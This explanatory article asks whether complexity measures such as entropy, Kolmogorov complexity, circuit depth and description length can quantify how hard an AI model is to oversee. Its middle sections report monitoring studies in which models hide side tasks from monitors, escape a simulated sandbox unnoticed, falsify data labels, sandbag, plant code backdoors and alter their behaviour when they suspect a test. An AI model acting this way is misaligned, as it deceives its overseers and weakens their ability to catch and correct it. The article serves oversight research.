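# Formal complexity measures for how hard an AI model is to oversee

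## What overseeing a model involves and what a complexity measure is

A complexity measure is a rule for assigning a number to an object based on how complex it is. The object can be a string of symbols, a source of data, a mathematical function or a trained neural network. Researchers in information theory, physics and computer science have proposed dozens of these rules, mostly for purposes unrelated to artificial intelligence. For example, Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, wanted to know how efficiently a telephone line or radio link could carry messages, and complexity theorists wanted to know which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time.

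AI developers and regulators have a newer use for such a number, which is to measure how hard a model is to oversee. Oversight means telling what a model is doing and whether it does what its developers and users intended, well enough to intervene. Some models seem harder to oversee than others, and a company choosing between two designs would like to know how much harder before it builds either one. Whether any existing complexity measure can supply that figure is an open question, partly because people use "difficulty" for several quantities. Oversight difficulty is, roughly, the effort an overseer needs to reach a given reliability. The interpretability burden is the effort needed to explain a model's internal workings to a stated accuracy. Capability is what tasks a model can complete and how reliably. It is distinct from oversight difficulty, since a very capable model that wrote down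 every step of its work in honest, plain English might be quite easy to oversee.

### How a language model runs

Most of the models in question are large language models, which process text as tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a typical layer has an attention step, which lets each position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, followed by a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds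 it to the end of the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 20 can use what the layers below it produced, at its own position or at earlier ones, but nothing from layer 21. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to go through written text, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. For example, a model multiplying two eight-digit numbers can write out the partial products, which become input to later passes. This working text is the model's chain of thought.

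What the model writes depends on its weights, the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 27 billion of them. Developers set the weights in two main stages. During pretraining, the training software runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. During reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely.

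Pretraining favours imitation of human writing, which tends to keep the chain of thought readable, while reinforcement learning on hard problems favours any text that helps to solve them, readable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that pretraining has so far shaped the chain of thought more, but that this may change if developers significantly scale up reinforcement learning.

### What an overseer can examine

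The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should catch. Developers now commonly use a second language model as the monitor, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

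An overseer of either kind can start with the model's outputs and actions, which include its answers, its code, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. (UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats messages between AI systems as a separate category, though for most purposes they are one more kind of output.) Watching actions works well when the harm is obvious, such as deleting a company's backups, but badly when the harm lies in a subtle flaw on line 4,000 of a program. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), an AISI report that draws on 25 expert interviews, therefore treats action monitoring as a minimum that is insufficient by itself.

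In the tests behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The chain of thought may show an intention to cheat even when the finished work shows no sign of it. But this evidence depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning and doing so candidly, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warned that the opportunity may be fragile. Newer results in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) support that warning. It reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes there.

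A developer can also inspect the model's internals, which are its weights and its activations, the numbers that the layers compute during a forward pass. The developer can read every one of these numbers exactly, but almost none of them means anything to a reader. Developers have begun to use linear probes in some products. These are simple classifiers that test for a chosen signal in the activations. Taylor considers the more advanced methods too immature for broad safety-critical use.

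A measure may be relevant to only one of these sources of evidence. For example, the number of weights in a model may matter a great deal to someone trying to explain its internals but hardly at all to someone reading its commands.

### Bits and entropy

The basic unit of most complexity measures is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, so the result carries three bits. In general, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more.

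Shannon entropy is the average of this quantity over everything a source of data might produce:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A good code can therefore store a thousand tosses of the biased coin in roughly 470 bits, while a thousand tosses of the fair coin need the full thousand. Entropy applies in the same way to a language model's prediction for the next token, which has many possible outcomes instead of two. It is low where the next word is nearly certain and high where many different words are plausible.

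Entropy, though, describes a source, not any single output. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss even if it lands heads a thousand times in a row. To measure the complexity of a single string, theorists turned to programs.

### Programs, and what no program can compute

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program it receives as input, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its finite memory. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops when run on a fixed universal machine. A string of a billion ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print "1" a billion times.

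This length is uncomputable, which means that no program can give the right value for every input, however long it runs. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. The same problem arises when searching for a shortest program. To prove that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter one, but some of those will still be running, and there is no general way to know whether they will ever print the string.

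Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that does. A file compressor produces such a bound, because the compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that prints the original. However, the user does not learn how far the bound lies above the true value, which is a serious defect when comparing AI models. If one network compresses to half the size of another, it may be simpler, or an engineer may have found a compression method that suits it.

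### Circuits, size and depth

Complexity theorists use circuits to describe how a computation divides into steps, which a program's length does not indicate. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

Adding eight numbers shows the difference between size and depth. Adding them one after another takes seven additions in a chain, so the circuit has size 7 and depth 7. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals, then adding the two remaining totals also takes seven additions, but the depth is 3. With enough processors working in parallel, depth determines how long the computation takes.

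A neural network is nearly a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny example with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each gate in their circuit either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds, and again replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 4. The output takes one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9, and the size, which is the number of gates, is 47.

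Many circuits can compute the same function, so the function's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. This definition needs a limit on size, because a lookup table of every possible input can be shallow but have exponentially many gates. At fixed numerical precision, a search through all the permitted circuits would eventually find the shallowest, so depth is computable, but finding that circuit is probably intractable for a real network. Researchers therefore exhibit one circuit and report its depth as an upper bound, as they would if depth were uncomputable.

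### Sorting the measures by question

Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, went looking for a single measure of complexity in the 1980s. He recounts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249* that he spent a month in a library basement collecting definitions, and found that nearly every field had its own set, which worked well there and transferred poorly. He later published the collection as "Measures of complexity: a non-exhaustive list", sorted by the question that a researcher might want to answer. Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016), in *Complex systems*, summarise his scheme:

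- How hard is the object to describe? Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity belong here.
- How hard is it to create? This group includes computational complexity, which counts the steps or memory a computation needs, and logical depth, Charles Bennett's term for the running time of a shortest or nearly shortest program for the object.
- How organised is it? One example is effective complexity, the length of a description of the object's regularities with the random detail left out.

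The physicist Rolf Landauer was critical of much of the literature that Lloyd was cataloguing. In 1988 he praised one of Lloyd's own proposals as among the few in the area that were "not conspicuously vacuous". Cosma Shalizi quotes the remark in his bibliography *Complexity Measures*.

Oversight also requires asking how hard the object is to explain and how hard it is to check. The difficulty of explaining it depends on the audience and on how accurate the explanation has to be. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to split a very large number into its prime factors, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. An overseer who can check a model's work in this way may not need to understand how the model did it.

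The five questions can have quite different answers for the same object. Three strings that Lloyd uses in the interview, each a billion digits long, illustrate this.

| Question | A billion ones | A billion coin tosses | First billion binary digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | A few words | About a billion bits | A short program |
| Create from that description | Fast | Fast | Much slower |
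| Organisation (effective complexity) | Low | Low | Low |
| Explain | One sentence | Nothing beyond "a coin did it" | Why the program's formula gives pi |
| Check | Read it through | Compare with a saved copy | Recompute it |

The coin tosses have by far the longest description, but they contain nothing to understand. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticises Kolmogorov complexity for this. It also describes the opposite problem, that a highly organised object can score low if a short program produces it after a very long run.

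Rule 110 is a more troubling case for an overseer. It governs a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. The halting problem therefore applies to it, and no general method can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern of cells will ever appear. An overseer could know the rule completely and still have no way to foresee what the cells will do except by running it.

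It is fair to count the starting row as part of the description. *Complexity measures for complex systems and complex objects* makes a similar point about the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed image that comes from a one-line formula. Picking out one particular square of the image also requires its coordinates, which can take any number of bits. But even with the starting row included, description length is a poor guide to how predictable a run is, because short starting rows can also lead to long and unpredictable runs.

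The same split can arise in AI systems. A network that had memorised a telephone directory would take many bits to describe, but an overseer could check any entry by looking it up. A compact program that searched through possible plans would take few bits to describe, but it might produce a plan that nobody had considered. An observer cannot always tell from the outside which kind of system they are looking at. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann said in an interview for Web of Stories that something that looks complicated may really be very simple, with a huge amount of computation behind it.

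## Deciding what the number should track

A network that had memorised a telephone directory would be easy to oversee and have almost no capability, but an expert might need months to explain which of its weights stored which number. A measure that tracked one of these quantities (difficulty of oversight, capability or difficulty of explanation) would get the others badly wrong, so anyone choosing a measure has to decide first which quantity matters.

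### Three targets that come apart

The three targets also diverge in real language models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the written reasoning of several frontier models for legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). The reasoning received good grades on hard benchmarks, so some of the most capable models of the time were also fairly easy to follow, even though their weights were as opaque as any other model's. Emmons and colleagues add that the grades describe a model's default behavior, and that developers still need separate tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

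GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, is close to the opposite case. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told it to complete a side task without alerting an observer. The model often wrote in its visible output that it was going to disguise the side task, which almost any overseer could catch. GPT-4 Turbo is weak by current standards, but nobody can fully explain how its weights produce even one of these sentences.

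The targets are still correlated. In the same tests, more capable agents were generally better at finishing the side task unnoticed. This makes it easy to mistake a measure of capability for a measure of oversight difficulty, especially if all the models compared are successive releases from one developer.

The right target depends on the decision. A company that plans to rely on monitors needs to measure oversight difficulty, while one that plans to certify a model by inspecting its weights needs to measure interpretability burden. For a regulator deciding which models to scrutinize at all, measuring capability may be enough.

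### Oversight difficulty as a relation

UK AISI's definition of monitorability leaves open who does the monitoring, on what tasks, and with how much effort. A measurable definition has to specify all three.

Let f(*m*, *t*, *o*, *b*) be the share of bad actions that escape notice when overseer *o* spends budget *b* on model *m* doing task *t*. Oversight difficulty is then either the value of f at a stated budget, or the smallest budget that brings f down to a stated level *r*:

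difficulty = min { *b* : f(*m*, *t*, *o*, *b*) ≤ *r* }

The overseer here includes what it has access to, so giving a monitor access to the chain of thought makes it a different overseer. The definition also needs a fixed rate of false alarms, because a monitor could otherwise avoid missing anything by flagging every run. METR sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of innocent runs.

Changing any one of the four inputs can change the result a great deal. With GPT-5 as the agent, METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks when they could not read its reasoning and 80% when they could. The strength of the monitor also matters. GPT-4 Turbo, as a monitor, read a transcript in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security weaknesses, and put the probability of a side task at zero. GPT-5 caught nearly every run with that side task. The task matters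 too, since GPT-5 more often missed side tasks that the agent could do inside its hidden reasoning, with only a short answer to write down afterward.

The budget is easiest to see in an outside audit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a review by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. It found low rates of misbehavior but did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time.

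A single number for a model is in effect an average over unspecified tasks, overseers and budgets. Such numbers also can't rank two models correctly for every overseer, because the order can reverse depending on what the overseer sees. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, while monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra. A developer who reads the reasoning could therefore find Astra harder to oversee than Sol, while a customer who sees only its actions could find it easier.

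A single number can still be useful if its publisher states the other three inputs and holds them fixed. Fuel-economy figures, for example, assume a standard driving cycle, and drivers know that their own mileage will differ.

### Scores from monitoring tests

Testing a candidate measure requires results from actual oversight. One of the most developed collections comes from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the correct answer. The tests come in three types:

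- Intervention: the testers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the problem has only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: the testers can reliably measure some property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

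The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Scores generally rise with the length of the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to this, because Astra writes less and sometimes nothing. The gap between Astra and Sol narrows at longer lengths but persists in a few environments. In one set of health questions, for example, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

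A higher score does not always mean a more transparent model. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra got the better action-only score because it usually hid them in a more conspicuous place. OpenAI says Astra was worse at hiding the violation but no less inclined to try. Another apparent advantage for Astra came mainly from two cases that the monitor had missed with Sol. The intervention tests are informative only where the change has a detectable effect, and a hint that sways one model may not affect another, so the two models' scores can be based on different questions.

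METR's prototype uses a simpler score, the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor fails to flag it. METR combined six main tasks with nine side tasks and tested many pairs of agents and monitors. When the monitors could not see any reasoning, the percentage tended to rise with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. METR found no convincing link between the percentage and the length of the tasks. It describes the work as early, with too few tasks and too little effort to get the best performance from the agents and monitors. Most of the agents also behaved very suspiciously, so the trend may not hold for agents that hide their behavior well.

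The choice of which runs to count can change a result like this considerably. UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. But the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. Someone testing a measure of oversight difficulty should probably use the 45%, because the 16% also depends on the model's willingness to attempt the escape.

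### The gap between overseer and overseen

METR's ratio suggests that what matters is how the agent compares with its monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, make this idea precise by borrowing the Elo rating system from chess. In each of their games, a Houdini tries to get away with something and a Guard tries to prevent it. Language models played both roles in many pairings, and each model received two ratings, E_G for its play as Guard and E_H for its play as Houdini. The probability that the Guard wins depends on the difference:

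P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it trails by 200 points, and 9% of the time when it trails by 400.

These ratings apply to only one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that as general capability increases, a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line once it can, and goes flat again when it cannot improve further. Models playing a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern.

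They then fitted the ratings for four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group through discussion | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing models is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
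| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column is for a 400-point gap in general capability between a trusted overseer and the model it ultimately has to control. The overseer can work up to that model in stages, with a trusted model vetting a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next, but every stage has to succeed. Debate's figure looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

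The differences between the games matter as much as the low success rates for anyone trying to score how hard a model is to oversee. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, so progress in AI would help the overseer. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more. Stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were about as likely to fool the Guard as those from weaker models. A measure could therefore predict the results of this game very well without measuring how well a model conceals a backdoor.

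The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, the Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and a language model decided who won each wargame. I would treat the percentages as illustrations of the method, and their dependence on the gap as the more useful finding.

### Expert hours and audits

For human overseers, the natural unit is the number of hours an expert needs to find a planted flaw or to explain a behavior to a stated accuracy. Hours are a budget, so they fit the definition above directly, and they can measure both oversight difficulty and the interpretability burden. However, the number of hours depends heavily on the expert and their tools, so a fair comparison needs several people to examine each model, which soon becomes expensive.

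Audits usually fix the time and record what the auditors find. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's lower rate may reflect better behavior in general or only when it suspects a test. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum, which Apollo gave as another reason not to treat the low rates as strong evidence.

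A real audit is also a poor test of a complexity measure because nobody knows what there was to find. In an auditing game, the answer is known because one team prepares the models and gives some of them a hidden property. Another team tries to identify those models, and its score is the share of all the models it classifies correctly in the time allowed. UK AISI used such a game in 2025 to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance. However, a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in training.

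*Loss of Oversight*, the UK AISI report from May 2026, argues that oversight currently works because of properties that AI systems happen to have and could lose, which would make such audits harder. Taylor identifies more than twenty ways this could happen as developers scale up training, give models more autonomy and try new designs. A model that recognises a test can change its behavior for the auditors, as Apollo feared. Today's systems store their memories as text, which an investigator can read after an incident, but future ones might store them as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. Developers might also adopt designs that reason entirely in internal states, although the experts Taylor interviewed disagreed about whether these will become dominant.

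Taylor adds that undesired behavior is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Questioning such a model or reading its chain of thought may reveal nothing until someone comes across the trigger.

In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For instance, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

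A complexity measure could plausibly detect some of these changes and would almost certainly miss others. A new form of memory alters a system's design, so a measure of the design might detect it. But a model can learn to recognise tests without any change to its design, and its trained weights would show no obvious sign of this. UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties. A measure that tracked only a few of them could make this worse if people mistook it for a complete one.

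### Six criteria for a candidate

The outcomes above provide something to predict. A useful measure also needs to be practical to compute and difficult to abuse. The later sections judge each candidate by the same six criteria:

1. Computable or boundable. Someone can calculate the number for a real network, or prove that it lies above or below a stated figure. Two upper bounds are not enough to rank two models.
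2. Unchanged by irrelevant re-encodings. Reordering the units within a layer changes the file that stores a model but nothing about what the model does or how hard it is to follow, so the number should stay the same. Some re-encodings do matter. A chain of thought in cipher carries the same information as the original, but a measure of oversight difficulty should go up.
3. Comparable across models. The number should mean the same thing for models with different designs, vocabularies and habits. At the "medium" reasoning setting, for example, Astra writes much less than Sol, so a comparison at that setting makes Astra look considerably worse than a comparison at equal lengths.
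4. Available before training or deployment. A company can change a design cheaply before training and with great difficulty afterwards. Redwood Research, for example, wants independently verified reports on opaque serial depth to cover internal prototypes as well as released models.
5. Predictive of an oversight outcome beyond model size. Larger models tend to be more capable, and more capable agents tend to evade monitors better, so almost anything that grows with size will correlate with missed misbehavior. A candidate has to distinguish between models of similar size.
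6. Hard to game. The cheapest way to improve the number should also make the model easier to oversee. Otherwise developers who have to meet a target will tend to improve the number alone.

Some of the criteria conflict. A number that depends only on a model's design is available early, but it must be the same for two models that share a design and differ in training, even if training has made one of them much better at recognising tests.

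### Scoring parameter count

The most obvious candidate is the number of parameters, or weights. It is a naive choice, but people already use it as a rough indication of how complex a model is, and any other measure will have to improve on it.

The number of weights is computable. The small network in the previous section, with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, has 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 weights. Anyone who has a large model's file can count its weights in a moment. Outsiders often lack the file, and many developers keep the count secret, but that is a problem of disclosure rather than computability.

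Reordering the units doesn't change the parameter count, but other changes that preserve the network's function can. For example, we can make an exact copy of one unit in the second hidden layer of the small network and halve the weight from each of the two units to the output. Together they contribute exactly what the original did, so the function stays the same, but the new unit's four incoming weights and one outgoing weight raise the count from 24 to 29. The count can also fall without changing the function. A 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights sometimes has so much repetition that it equals the product of two smaller tables, 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, which reduces a million parameters to 20,000.

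Parameter counts are only partly comparable between models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the sub-networks, so the total number of parameters can be many times the number used for any one token. Neither figure is clearly the right one to compare with an ordinary model, which uses all its weights for every token. The total seems more relevant to someone explaining the whole network, and the smaller figure to someone tracing a single answer.

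On availability, parameter count does as well as any measure could, because engineers choose it before training starts.

Parameter count fails the test of prediction by definition, because a measure passes only if it adds predictive power beyond model size. It also cannot account for some of the largest differences in the results above. When METR let monitors read GPT-5's reasoning, the catch rate rose by 28 percentage points, though GPT-5 had the same number of parameters in both conditions. Size may still predict a fair amount across a wide range of models, which is why it makes a good baseline.

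Parameter count is easy to game. A developer could replace one large model with several smaller ones that pass messages to each other, and report only the size of each. It could also run the same layers several times within each forward pass, which could let the model carry out more consecutive steps without writing anything down. The parameter count would not change, but a monitor that relies on the chain of thought would have less to read.

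## Counting the bits needed to describe a model

A redundant copy of a unit raises a network's parameter count. Counting the bits needed to describe the network mostly avoids this problem, because "repeat unit 3" is a short instruction however many weights the unit has. The ideal version of this count is Kolmogorov complexity, which practical versions can only approximate.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

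For a string *s* and a universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity is

K_U(*s*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *s* }

where *p* ranges over all programs. The value depends on the machine or, equivalently, on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

|K_U(*s*) − K_V(*s*)| ≤ *c*

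This holds because the shortest program for *s* in V's language will run on U if we put an interpreter for V's language in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever *s* is, so K_U(*s*) is at most K_V(*s*) plus that length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

For very long strings the constant is negligible, so theorists can usually ignore the choice of language, but the choice matters more when comparing two particular AI models. An interpreter for a language such as Python takes millions of bits, and if the complexities of two models differ by less than that, which one is simpler can depend on the language. There is also no limit on how large the constant can be. A language could have a one-letter command that prints all the weights of Gemma 3, which would make Gemma 3 one of the simplest objects in that language. The theorem would still hold, with a constant about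 the size of Gemma 3.

Conditional complexity, K(*s* | *t*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *t* as input. A fine-tuned copy of a model may take hundreds of billions of bits to describe from scratch but far fewer given the original. Unlike plain complexity, conditional complexity can therefore account for what an overseer already knows.

Searching for the shortest program is the obvious way to compute K, but it fails because of the halting problem, and a short argument by contradiction rules out every other method. Suppose that a program of one million bits computed K. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. The second program would need only a few lines beyond the first, so it would be barely longer than a million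 bits, yet it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print.

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the field, used a similar argument to show that lower bounds on complexity mostly can't be proved either. For any consistent proof system, there is a threshold that no particular string's complexity can be proved to exceed, and it is tiny compared with the size of a modern model. So although a developer can prove an upper bound on a model's complexity, an auditor can't prove that one model is more complex than another.

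### File compressors

The simplest substitute for K is an ordinary file compressor such as zip or bzip2. Many compressors build on the work of Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, who measured a string by the number of new phrases in it. One version of their method reads from left to right and ends a phrase as soon as it differs from every earlier one. Fifteen ones become 1, 11, 111, 1111, 11111, which is five phrases. The less regular string 011001100010101 becomes 0, 1, 10, 01, 100, 010, 101, which is seven. The gap grows with length, so a million ones give about 1,400 phrases while a million coin tosses give more than 50,000.

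The first million binary digits of pi would also give more than 50,000, even though a short program can print them. This kind of compressor exploits only repetition, and pi's digits have no more of it than coin tosses do. The same problem arises with an untrained neural network. Its weights usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, so a few lines of code and a seed can reproduce them all, but zip can hardly shrink them.

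Zip does little better after training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, zipped three open language models with about 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the files shrank by 20.7%, 20.5% and 20.6%. Because the reduction was almost the same each time, the zipped size added practically no information beyond the parameter count.

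### Two-part and prequential codes

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces the universal programming language with a chosen family of statistical models. The best model is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data | model)

that is, the bits for the model plus the bits for the data once the receiver has the model. In its simplest form, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls "crude" two-part MDL, the sender transmits one part after the other.

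Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. Sending the results without a model takes 1,000 bits. If sender and receiver agree that heads has probability 0.7, each head takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515 bits, and each tail takes log₂(1/0.3), or 1.737 bits. Sending the results then takes 700 × 0.515 + 300 × 1.737, or about 881 bits.

The receiver also needs the 0.7. Picking it from a list of all 1,001 possible proportions would take about 10 bits, but Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, note that a better choice of list brings this down to roughly ½ log₂ 1,000, or 5 bits. Around 30 values are enough, because 1,000 tosses can't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.70 from one of 0.71. The total is about 886 bits. (For neural networks, the learning coefficient takes over the role that the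 number of parameters plays in this kind of formula, as a later section explains.)

The sender can also avoid transmitting the 0.7. Both sides start by giving heads a probability of ½ and revise it after every toss. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, they give heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. This is a prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". Early tosses take more bits than they would if both sides knew the bias, and the excess shrinks as the estimate improves. The total is again about 886 bits, regardless of the order of heads and tails. The 5 bits above 881 are the total excess from having to estimate the bias during the tosses.

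The same method works for a neural network. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this for each remaining batch. By the end, the receiver can rebuild the trained network without being sent any weights. The regret is the length of this code minus the length of the code for the same labels under the final network, so it corresponds to the 5 bits.

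Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, under conditions that include the network fitting its training labels well. They computed the expected regret for 540 image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap.

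Prequential codes work less well for language models because they must use bits to encode every surprising word in the training text, including those from which the model learns nothing. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Requential Coding* that for models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. In their alternative, a student model generates candidate training samples and a teacher model selects among them. The code records only the selections, which require bits only where the two models' predictions differ. This code used less than 4 bits per parameter. It also reversed the usual ranking by size, with larger models needing fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, over a hundredfold range of parameter counts.

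A code based on the stored weights makes the larger model more complex, while one based on training can make it simpler. Both give valid upper bounds, so it is hard to defend a single figure. The requential code also describes only the student, so measuring an existing model requires first training a student to imitate it.

### Weights, outputs and functions

It also matters what exactly gets compressed. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, in which every answer is the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. One of their addition networks has at least four plausible description lengths:

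| Object | Way of describing it | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A number from 0 to 112 | 7 bits |
| The function | The rule, as a line of code | A few hundred bits |
| The function | A table of all 12,769 answers | 87,000 bits |
| The weights | 32 bits for each | Over 6 million bits |

The weights and the software that runs them form one program that computes the function, so the function can't be much more complex than the weights. It can be far simpler, as it is here once the network has learned the rule. The complexity of an output is measured separately. Given the model and the prompt, a predictable answer takes very few bits to describe, even if the model is enormous.

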